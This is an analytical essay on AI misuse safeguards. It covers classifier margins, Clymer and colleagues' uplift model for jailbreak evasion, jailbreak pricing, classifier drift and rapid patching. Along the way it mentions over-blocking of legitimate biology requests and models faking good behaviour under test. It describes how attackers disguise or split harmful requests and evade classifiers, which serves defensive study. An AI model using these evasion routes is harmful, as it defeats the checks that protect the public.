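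In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it first offered to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for people who test systems by attacking them. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, restricting access to GPT-6 Cyber sets a limit, because a jailbreak of the public model can't unlock abilities that only GPT-6 Cyber has. But that limit is very high, since Astra alone meets the Critical threshold.

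#### Leaks from vetted users

A vetted user can misuse the model, share an account or have a password stolen. If each user has an independent 0.1% chance per year of being involved in such an incident, the chance of at least one in a year is about 10% with 100 users and 99% with 5,000. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. A Verge report on Anthropic's June launch, copied in techyes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos*, calls Project Glasswing "not entirely watertight".

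A leaked account is still less dangerous than a published jailbreak, because the developer can close the account once somebody notices. OpenAI introduced extra identity checks, account security requirements and monitoring with GPT-6 Cyber. These measures help with stolen passwords but are less useful against an approved user whose harmful work looks like the work the developer approved.

#### Benefits to defenders

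Restrictions also keep the model from people who would use it well. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in 12 days, work that the company says used to take a larger team months. The EU's cybersecurity agency and a partner body used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws found in the review and confirmed 95% of those 88.

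These figures come from the companies and their partners, and Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 flaws were severe or how many have been fixed. Anthropic expects that checking the findings will become the bottleneck. If it does, ten times as many defenders with access to the model would not fix ten times as many flaws, and the loss from restricting access would be smaller than an estimate based on the raw counts.

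Some security researchers make the stronger objection that limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Whether they are right depends on how capable those open models are compared with the restricted ones. If attackers already have something nearly as good, restricting the better model mostly slows down defenders.

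### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

A classifier can also leave room for error. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, which professional testers also do
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign uses, such as debugging

Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a *safety margin*, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

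Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100, and harmful requests normally score above 70. If it blocks everything above 70, a disguise that lowers scores by 20 lets through harmful requests that would have scored up to 90. If it leaves a margin by blocking everything above 40, the same disguise lets through only requests that would have scored up to 60, none of them harmful. But no practical margin can stop a disguise that lowers the score by nearly 100, such as one that makes a request for ransomware look like a request for a soup recipe.

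Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A *minor* jailbreak unblocks only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour but little else, while a *universal* one unblocks a whole class of such behaviour. By 30 June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, including the one that led to the suspension.

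Anthropic expects narrow harmful jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity, because attackers can do little with them. But in cybersecurity, a single answer can be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets assessors raise a narrow technique's score if, for example, it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The score also depends on what other tools can do. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

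It can be hard to tell where the margin ends for the same reason. Anthropic counts a search for software flaws as low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaws, and as high-risk if they could not. The requests in the two cases may differ only in the attached code, so the classifier would have to judge how hard the flaws are to find before anyone has found them.

#### The cost to ordinary users

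False alarms outnumber correct blocks when few requests are harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. A larger margin raises this ratio.

In Anthropic's testing, 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a block, but the blocks mostly affected people in certain fields. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. It argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting Fable 5 answer questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained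 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. But it did not publish how often disguised requests got through before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up for the 85%.

OpenAI varies the margin by user, so Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Most users therefore get fewer false alarms, but the approach depends on OpenAI recognising the risky accounts, and an attacker can try to look like an ordinary user. OpenAI also warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks not directly related to cybersecurity.

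### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access or adjust a classifier. Keeping the weights secret does not fully solve the problem, because a competitor can train another model on the restricted model's answers, which is called distillation. Amodei said he worries less about the commercial threat from distillation than about copies that inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

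Because OpenAI could not intervene after releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to how much the model would add to what attackers already had. On most biology tests, an existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that had not had the extra training. After the extra training, gpt-oss generally scored higher than the other models, but they had not been given that training, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

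Risk can build up even when developers correctly compare each new model with existing ones. If they accept any open-weight model that scores at most three points above the best one available, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk, and warn that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

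## Turning the effort of a jailbreak into an estimate of risk

To judge whether a model's safeguards make it safe enough to release, a developer has to compare how long attackers would need to get past them with how long attackers are willing to spend. When AISI's experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, that much work might deter somebody with a passing interest in poisons, but it would barely matter to somebody who has set aside six months to make one.

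Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, propose a way to make this comparison. They imagine a developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less expected harm than a chosen threshold. To do this, it writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

### AISI's five steps

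The safety case follows a procedure from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which asks a developer to:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming
2. list the planned safeguards, including any that keep attackers off the system entirely and any that keep the other safeguards effective over time
3. gather evidence that the safeguards work, such as results from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks
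4. plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them

AISI recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in letting them criticise the final justification, and in publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

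These steps do not establish how hard a model has to be to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the questions of how to measure the effectiveness of safeguards and what threshold on that measure corresponds to a given level of risk. It presents the safety case as one way to answer both.

### Measuring how long evasion takes

The attacker in the safety case is a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt to cause harm counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers and account bans. It also verifies users' identities, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to block known ones.

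Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attacker's plan. Red-teamers then try to get the answers out of the safeguarded model. They can word a request however they like, split it up, take the requests in any order and combine parts of several answers. A grader scores each submission from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the result a *safeguard evasion cost curve*.

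The grading rules affect the curve. In the main version of the test, red-teamers don't know the right answers but can resubmit as often as a rate limit allows. A real attacker who followed wrong instructions would lose time, so a more realistic test would penalise wrong submissions. But the penalty only works if the red-teamers can't find the answers elsewhere, and in a long test they will eventually get requests they have already fulfilled. The most cautious option is to tell the red-teamers the answers and see whether they can get the model to produce them.

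Account bans need a separate test. While red-teamers look for jailbreaks, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. Actually banning them would leave them less time to search and make the results more erratic. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't try. Suppose a red-teamer fulfils 20 requests in 60 hours and would have lost four accounts. If each new account takes 15 hours to get, the curve shows 20 requests after 120 hours.

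Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long any number of requests would take to fulfill. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the combined curve. If the red-teamer fulfilled the 20 requests at a steady pace, 50 requests should take about 300 hours. But if most of the 20 came in the last hour, after the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, the other 30 would take hardly any extra time.

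### The uplift model

*Uplift* is the increase in expected harm that an AI system causes compared with a world without it. To calculate uplift, Clymer and colleagues estimate the annual risk *R* with and without the model and subtract:

uplift = *R*_post − *R*_none,

where "post" refers to the model with safeguards and "none" to the situation in which the developer releases no model. In each case,

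*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts a year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money, for example.
- *t* is the total time an attacker spends on an attempt.
- *f*(*t*) is the probability density of that time, so it describes how long people persist before they stop.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it.

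The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Multiplying it by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success gives the expected annual damage.

The function *p* differs between situations. Experts estimate *p*_none, the curve for attackers without the model. They also estimate *p*_pre, the curve for attackers with the helpful-only model, with the help of capability tests. The developer then calculates *p*_post, the curve for the model with safeguards, from the evasion times:

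*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

*Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per week with the helpful-only model, so making *r* requests with that model takes *r*/*Q* weeks. *E*(*r*) is the total extra time the attacker needs to evade the safeguards for those *r* requests. According to the equation, an attacker with the safeguarded model reaches the same chance of success as one with the helpful-only model, but later. In this analysis, safeguards therefore reduce risk only because some attackers give up before they finish.

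Clymer and colleagues' formula for *R*_none appears to mistakenly use *p*_pre instead of *p*_none, which they define for this purpose. As printed, the formula would make the baseline equal to the risk from the helpful-only model, so a model with safeguards could never have positive uplift.

### A worked example

Suppose an attempt requires 50 answers from the model. An attacker with the helpful-only model gets five answers a week, so they finish in 10 weeks. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and anyone who stops earlier has none. Thirty percent of attackers persist for at least 10 weeks, and 5% persist for at least 20.

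Because *p*(*t*) is zero before the attacker finishes and 10% afterwards, the integral is 10% of the share of attackers who persist long enough. For the helpful-only model, that is 10% × 30%, or 3% per attempt. If evasion adds 10 weeks, attackers need 20 weeks, and the chance falls to 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra 10 weeks, the chance returns to 3%. We also assume that an attempt without the model has a 0.2% chance of success.

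| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who persist | Success per attempt | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10 | 30% | 3% | 2.8 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Safeguards, shared universal jailbreak | 10 | 30% | 3% | 2.8 |

With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the expected extra damage is $560 million a year without safeguards and $60 million with them. A developer with a threshold of $100 million could release the safeguarded model, but the expected damage would far exceed that threshold once the jailbreak appeared.

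The result depends as much on attackers' patience as on the safeguards. If 15% of attackers, rather than 5%, persisted for 20 weeks, the uplift would be 1.3 points, or $260 million a year, even though the safeguards would be just as hard to evade.

Using only the average evasion time can also underestimate the risk. *E*(*r*) is a random variable, because some attackers will be luckier or more skilled than others. Suppose half of the attackers get past the safeguards at once and half need 20 extra weeks. The average is still 10 weeks, and a developer who put only that average into the equation would get a 0.5% chance of success. But the attackers who get past at once have a 3% chance, so the chance over all attackers is at least 1.5%.

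The example also helps to interpret AISI's seven hours. If a novice could find a universal jailbreak in seven hours and keep using it, the attempt would take 10 weeks and one day, and the safeguards would deter almost nobody. But AISI expects novices to be far slower than its experts. A novice who took 50 times as long would need 350 hours, close to the 10 weeks of evasion in the example, which is 400 hours at 40 hours a week. To judge from the expert time whether safeguards work well or barely matter, the developer therefore also needs to know how novices compare with experts and whether they can copy somebody else's jailbreak.

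### Simplifications in the model

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, but a widely reported jailbreak might encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. A developer can allow for this by choosing a high value for *a*, but it would have to guess how high.

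It also assumes that attempts are independent. The average damage doesn't depend on this assumption, because averages add up even when attempts succeed or fail together. But the developer must include the chance of a shared jailbreak in the average. If 30% of attempts in the example benefit from one, the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or 1.25%, and the uplift is more than three times the table's figure for safeguards alone.

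A further assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with a helpful-only model, and just spend longer on them. An attacker who meets a refusal would presumably look in a textbook or ask a different model instead if that were quicker than finding a jailbreak, so the assumption can overstate the effort that evasion takes.

Assuming that the model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes can also make the risk estimate too high. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, reports that refusals were often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, which can lead people to pursue approaches that won't work while making them more confident. Such answers could lower even a persistent attacker's chance of success, but the equation for *p*_post has no term for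 this.

### Are the requests representative?

The evasion curves are only as good as the list of requests. Clymer and colleagues want the requests to cover every stage of the plan in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards should not see the list, since they might fit the safeguards to it. If some requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can use safer substitutes, but it has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests.

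It is hard to know what a real attacker would need, because few people have carried out such plans with an AI model and even fewer have told researchers about it. The safety case therefore relies on expert judgement for this claim.

Attackers may also get useful help without asking anything that looks harmful. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who has a weak model that answers everything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model can't do the hard parts of the task, so the attacker gets help with them by asking the strong model questions that appear innocuous. Red-teamers in the safety case can do the same, but they have to think of it. If they concentrate on getting past refusals, the curves will show long evasion times for information that an attacker could have got by asking harmless-looking questions.

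In the 2026 novice study, safeguards did not meaningfully hinder people working on dual-use biology tasks, and access to language models often raised novices' performance to expert level or higher. Developers may have meant to allow many of these requests, since legitimate researchers make them too. But attackers spend no time evading safeguards on requests that are allowed. If the safeguards in the example allow 30 of the 50 requests and each of the other 20 takes as long to evade as before, evasion adds four weeks instead of 10. Some attackers who would have given up before 20 weeks would now finish.

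### Are the tested safeguards the deployed ones?

A test overstates evasion time if its safeguards are stronger than those the public will face. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and for different groups of customers. It recommends assessing each major configuration separately. Novices can choose whichever version available to them has the weakest safeguards, so a single curve for the version with the strongest safeguards would be of little use in estimating the risk.

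In the safety case, the developer updates the safeguards once a day in deployment but can update them more often in the test. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests before the next daily update, while Clymer and colleagues expect a novice to have use for only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore also runs an update whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative, on the grounds that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day.

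This reasoning fails if attackers can save answers for later. Somebody with a working jailbreak could ask all 50 questions in one afternoon and use the answers over the next 10 weeks. In the test, if every update blocked the jailbreak in use, the same 50 requests would take 17 jailbreaks. At seven hours per jailbreak, evasion would take 119 hours in the test and seven in deployment. Attackers can't foresee every question, because some depend on how the earlier steps went, so the real difference would probably be smaller. Still, a cautious developer would let red-teamers use a jailbreak for a full day before blocking it.

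During the test, the developer should also make updates only in response to jailbreaks it could detect in deployment. Red-teamers submit their successful answers for grading. If the developer used those submissions to block the red-teamers' methods, it would be relying on information that real attackers don't provide.

### Is the red team good enough?

The safety case requires red-teamers who are, on average, more competent than individual novices, have at least the same resources and have good reasons to try hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and recruit members of the public through a bounty programme. Both groups could use whatever novices can, including other AI models, social media, black markets and a cash budget. They should also know at least as much about the safeguards as novices will after release.

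Contractors who own shares in the developer might prefer not to find a jailbreak that delays a profitable release, so Clymer and colleagues would rule out shares. The developer would pay contractors a wage and a bonus that rises with the amount of risk they reveal, and would pay bounty participants only for results. Red-teamers might also get bored, so the developer would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest.

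Dropping them could mean missing some jailbreaks, because a contractor who fails at most requests may still be the only one to try an unusual approach that works. On the hardest Crucible challenges, very few people succeeded, and they would have been hard to identify in advance. Clymer and colleagues also want a diverse team, and a developer may have to choose between diversity and high average scores.

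### A strong team and a larger public

Even a team that meets all these conditions may find fewer jailbreaks than the public. The safety case compares one red-teamer with one novice, but a novice in deployment can also use what everyone else finds.

In the earlier example, 20 red-teamers had a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak before release. Suppose that the 100,000 users are each a tenth as productive per hour as a red-teamer, and each searches for half an hour every month. Together, they would have a 39% chance of finding the jailbreak in the first month and a 95% chance within six months. Each red-teamer is far more able than any one novice, as the safety case requires, but a novice only has to find the jailbreak online once another user has posted it.

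Even when the red team succeeds, the developer can miss the same problem by combining the curves in the wrong way. Suppose one of the 20 red-teamers soon finds a universal jailbreak and the other 19 never do. If the developer treats the 20 curves as a sample of how attackers will fare, it will conclude that one attacker in 20 evades the safeguards with almost no effort. In the worked example, this would raise the estimated chance of success per attempt only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. But if an attacker who finds the jailbreak in deployment shares it, the chance would rise to 3%. When people can copy a method, the best red-teamer's curve gives a better estimate of risk than the average.

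Clymer and colleagues recognise that more people search for jailbreaks after release, and that some may share what they find without wanting to misuse it. They therefore have the red team keep searching during deployment and simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to see how soon the developer must respond. At the time of release, the red team's curves show how long evasion takes with only the jailbreaks known so far, so the safety case's argument that risk will stay low depends on the developer noticing new ones.

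### Does the model behave the same way?

Red-team results apply to deployment only if the model responds to a red-teamer's request as it would to an attacker's. The safety case supports this with the claim that the distribution shift between the two is small. The claim is plausible for the wording of requests, since both groups want the same information and try to disguise what they are doing. It is less plausible for the number of people searching for jailbreaks or the methods they will have a year later. The safety case addresses these differences through continued testing.

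Clymer and colleagues then consider why a model might behave very differently even when the requests are similar. The developer might have missed a rare kind of misbehaviour, someone might have tampered with the training data, or the model might be faking good behaviour during tests. They find all three implausible for this threat. They think a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that favour helping novices cause large-scale harm, and models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The judgement about faking dates from May 2025, and models have since become better at recognising tests, so a developer would now need newer evidence that its model lacks this ability.

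### Inputs that are hard to measure

Red-teaming supplies only *E*(*r*). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist, and the chances of success with and without the model. If the estimates of *a*, *D* and the chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, the estimated risk could be 27 times too high or too low.

Tests of what models know are a weak basis for *p*_pre. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models rapidly reached top scores on the publicly described tests that developers report most often. Even tests of practical laboratory skills leave out many real complications, so a top score does not show that a novice with the model would succeed. Developers disclose too little about most other evaluations for Epoch AI to say much about their quality.

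Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure uplift directly in people, by finding out how much more harm someone could do with a model than with conventional tools. A study could provide points on *p*_pre and *p*_none by giving one group the helpful-only model and another group a search engine, and following both for several weeks. The study could not let participants complete a real weapon, so experts would still have to estimate the chance of success from a harmless substitute task.

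Some of the uncertainty cancels if a developer estimates only how much the safeguards reduce risk. In the worked example, the safeguards cut the chance of success by a factor of six, which doesn't depend on *a*, *D* or the 10% success rate. It depends only on what fraction of the attackers who would persist for 10 weeks would also persist for 20. That fraction is estimated from surveys of experts, and red-teaming can't improve the estimate.

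Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they believe an uncertain model is generally better than none. A developer can allow for the uncertainty by using cautious estimates, but the errors from excess caution multiply. If five quantities that are multiplied together are each too pessimistic by a factor of two, the estimated risk is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

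### Harms that need few requests

The method suits attacks that take weeks and need many answers. If an attack needed five answers instead of 50, and evading the safeguards took as long per answer as in the worked example, the attack would take two weeks with safeguards and one without. Most people willing to spend one week on an attack would probably spend two, so the safeguards would prevent little harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for such threats, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond.

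They also see a difficulty in fields such as cybersecurity, where there are too many ways to cause harm for any list of requests to cover. They suggest testing requests that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, for instance because they closely resemble harmless work. If red-teamers can't get even those answered, attackers probably can't get the rest answered. The developer would need evidence that the chosen requests are among the easiest.

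### Prices for jailbreaks

More recent work measures evasion effort in other units. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the success of automated attacks against the amount of computation they use, so developers can compare attacks and models at equal levels of computation. It argues that developers should aim to make attacks require enough computation to deter realistic attackers, without expecting perfect robustness. But how much is enough depends on how much computation attackers are willing to use, which the curves don't show.

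In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure effort in dollars. They work at or with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models. They define a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Their hypothetical attacker draws candidate jailbreaks from a large pool, tries each on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about 100 more. The cost is what this attacker would expect to pay for model access before confirming one universal jailbreak.

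The price depends a good deal on how it is defined. For cybersecurity requests to Grok 4.5, this attacker would spend an estimated $206, while one who skipped the quick check and tested every candidate in full would spend $954. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives only $24 for the same domain. That figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which counts near-copies of one jailbreak separately. Timm and colleagues report that the choice of method changes the prices but not the ranking of the models.

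A search for universal jailbreaks found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,200 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates works, the success rate is at most about three in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 candidates on average. At a rate of three in 1,000, an attacker would still have a 14% chance of success within the first 50 candidates.

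The bound is also within the budget of the novice in the safety case, who has up to $30,000. It applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, which most novices lack, but it excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Having experts choose the candidates increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some of the weaker models. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker, so their prices, like *E*(*r*), measure the effort of evasion. A developer would still need the rest of the uplift model to estimate harm.

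No common method for that last step had emerged by late 2025. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that the effectiveness of safeguards remained uncertain, partly because researchers had few shared measures of real-world performance. GovAI's report likewise finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model then performs.

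FAR.AI's results also raise a problem for the baseline in the uplift model. FAR.AI puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attacker can switch models if one refuses. The baseline is the risk if the developer doesn't release its model, so it should include what attackers can do with competitors' models. Suppose two companies in the worked example offer equally capable models, both easy to jailbreak. Each company can correctly say that attackers would have a 3% chance of success without its model, so its own uplift is zero. Yet together the two models raise the chance from 0.2% to 3%, and neither company can lower it by improving only its own safeguards.

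## Finding and fixing jailbreaks after release

If an attack takes ten weeks of work with a model, a jailbreak that works for only two weeks may do little harm. A developer that expects the public to find jailbreaks can therefore still argue that its model is acceptably safe, as long as it fixes each one before attackers can complete an attack. This argument depends on both how long the safeguards hold and how quickly the developer reacts.

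### Three policies

Clymer and colleagues build this idea into their safety case. Their developer follows three policies:

1. Before release, test the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and release it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. Keep testing the safeguards for as long as the model is in use.
3. If the tests predict that risk will pass the threshold, correct the deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

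Under the second policy, red-teamers can spend months searching and, as before release, can use anything a novice could find or buy. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak, the red team can use it too, and the measured evasion time falls at once. The developer would also buy any jailbreak that a novice could conceivably afford. It would still miss a jailbreak that its finder neither posts nor sells.

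Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. It stands for a developer's cautious estimate of how long it will need to respond, and they suggest practising the response before release. The month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so if a jailbreak circulates for two months before anyone at the company notices, attackers have three months to use it.

### A jailbreak that appears overnight

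To find out whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly fail. Attackers start at random times and make slow progress against the safeguarded model. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and every attacker then progresses as fast as someone using the helpful-only model. An attacker who had reached a 2% chance of success continues from the point where a helpful-only user would have a 2% chance. The researchers average the results of many runs.

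In their example, risk climbs quickly after the jailbreak and then levels off. It passes the threshold after three months, so a developer that responds within one month has two months to spare. The published pseudo-code appears to double-count the progress made before the jailbreak. If so, it overstates the later risk, which makes the estimate conservative.

The three-month figure depends on the values chosen for how long an attack takes without safeguards, how many attempts are under way, how long attackers persist, and how far the normal level of risk is below the threshold. Attackers' progress before the jailbreak also matters, as the earlier worked example shows. In that example, an attack needs 50 answers, and an attacker gets five a week from the helpful-only model.

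Suppose first that the safeguards are so strong that no attacker has any answers before the jailbreak appears. Every attacker then needs the full ten weeks, and a developer that fixes the jailbreak after four weeks stops them all at 20 answers.

In the worked example, however, the safeguards only halve attackers' pace, to two and a half answers a week if the extra time is spread evenly. An attacker who started 12 weeks before the jailbreak already has 30 answers and gets the other 20 within the four weeks. Because the jailbreak doubles every attacker's pace, attempts finish twice as often from the first day. The expected damage doubles from $100 million a year to $200 million. Without the model it would be $40 million, so the extra damage due to the model rises from $60 million to $160 million and immediately passes the $100 million threshold. Fast repair is therefore a poor substitute for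 strong safeguards, because weak ones let attackers make progress before the jailbreak appears.

A short attack can also finish before the developer fixes the jailbreak. If an attack needs only five answers, an attacker who starts on the day of the jailbreak finishes in a week, three weeks before the developer's one-month deadline for a fix. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

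A fix also cannot take back answers that an attacker has already saved. The simulation also leaves out people who might be attracted by news of a jailbreak. If an attack takes ten weeks, fixing the jailbreak promptly would stop most of these people before they finished, but if it takes one week, the fix would come too late.

### Classifiers that lose accuracy

Developers have to detect a jailbreak before they can fix it. Classifiers can help, but they become less accurate as users move on to new methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) measured this decline with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The share of jailbreaks missed by a classifier trained only on the first month of prompts rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

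The researchers then retrained the classifier every week. Each week's version labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and they trained the next version on those labels as if they were all correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%. Retraining on the true labels, which would require people to check every prompt, did no better.

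The method works only if jailbreaks change slowly enough for last week's classifier to recognise most of this week's. It also needs enough human labels to begin with. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained every two months, the classifier did no better than one they never retrained. Completely new kinds of jailbreak were a bigger problem. The classifier retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of successful prompts from two automated attacks that were not in its training data.

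Only some of the data that Piet and colleagues describe as real user interactions fits that description. The harmless prompts came from real conversations, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were copies of just 76 prompts from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers simulated each day's attacks by drawing ten prompts, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and adding harmful questions to them. A classifier trained on a prompt can easily recognise the next copy. The researchers also left out attacks that take several messages and assumed that attackers don't try to get around the classifier. The 0.3% is therefore a reasonable target for jailbreaks that many people copy, but it is weak evidence about someone who is developing a new one.

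For new methods, Piet and colleagues propose *active monitoring*, which recognises a jailbreak by its effect:

1. The system picks out conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the wording around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful questions into the same wording, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
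4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

This method caught 51% of the successful prompts from one automated attack and 79% from the other. But it also raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, or 100,000 in every 10 million, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the classifier automatically. It can detect a jailbreak only after the model has given a harmful answer, so the first person to use a new jailbreak always receives that answer.

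*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a statistical detector that doesn't need to know whether a jailbreak worked. It also points out that a test designed for a single check no longer guarantees its false alarm rate if developers monitoring a service repeat it as data arrive and stop at the first alarm. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, 20 independent checks would have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

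### Patching from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how many examples a developer needs to block a new jailbreak. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six attack methods. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method, applied to other harmful requests, and the researchers trained a classifier on them.

Training the classifier on the original examples and their imitations cut the success rate of new attacks by the same methods by 99.6%, on average across three models of the time. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the methods, such as one that used a different code to disguise the request, by 93.6%. When the classifier trained only on the original examples, 12% of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations. The patched classifier blocked hardly any more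 harmless requests than before.

The result for altered attacks matters more in practice, since people who find that a jailbreak has stopped working will change it. An altered attack that used to work half the time would still work about 3% of the time after the patch, so someone who kept trying could still succeed. Peng and colleagues designed the altered versions themselves, but real attackers could keep adjusting a jailbreak until it got past the patched classifier. The researchers acknowledge that people who know how the patching works might design attacks around it.

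They list conditions under which rapid patching would reduce misuse. The developer must find jailbreaks and update its system quickly, and no single failure can be too harmful. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for something dangerous, because the developer may then see the method before it does any damage.

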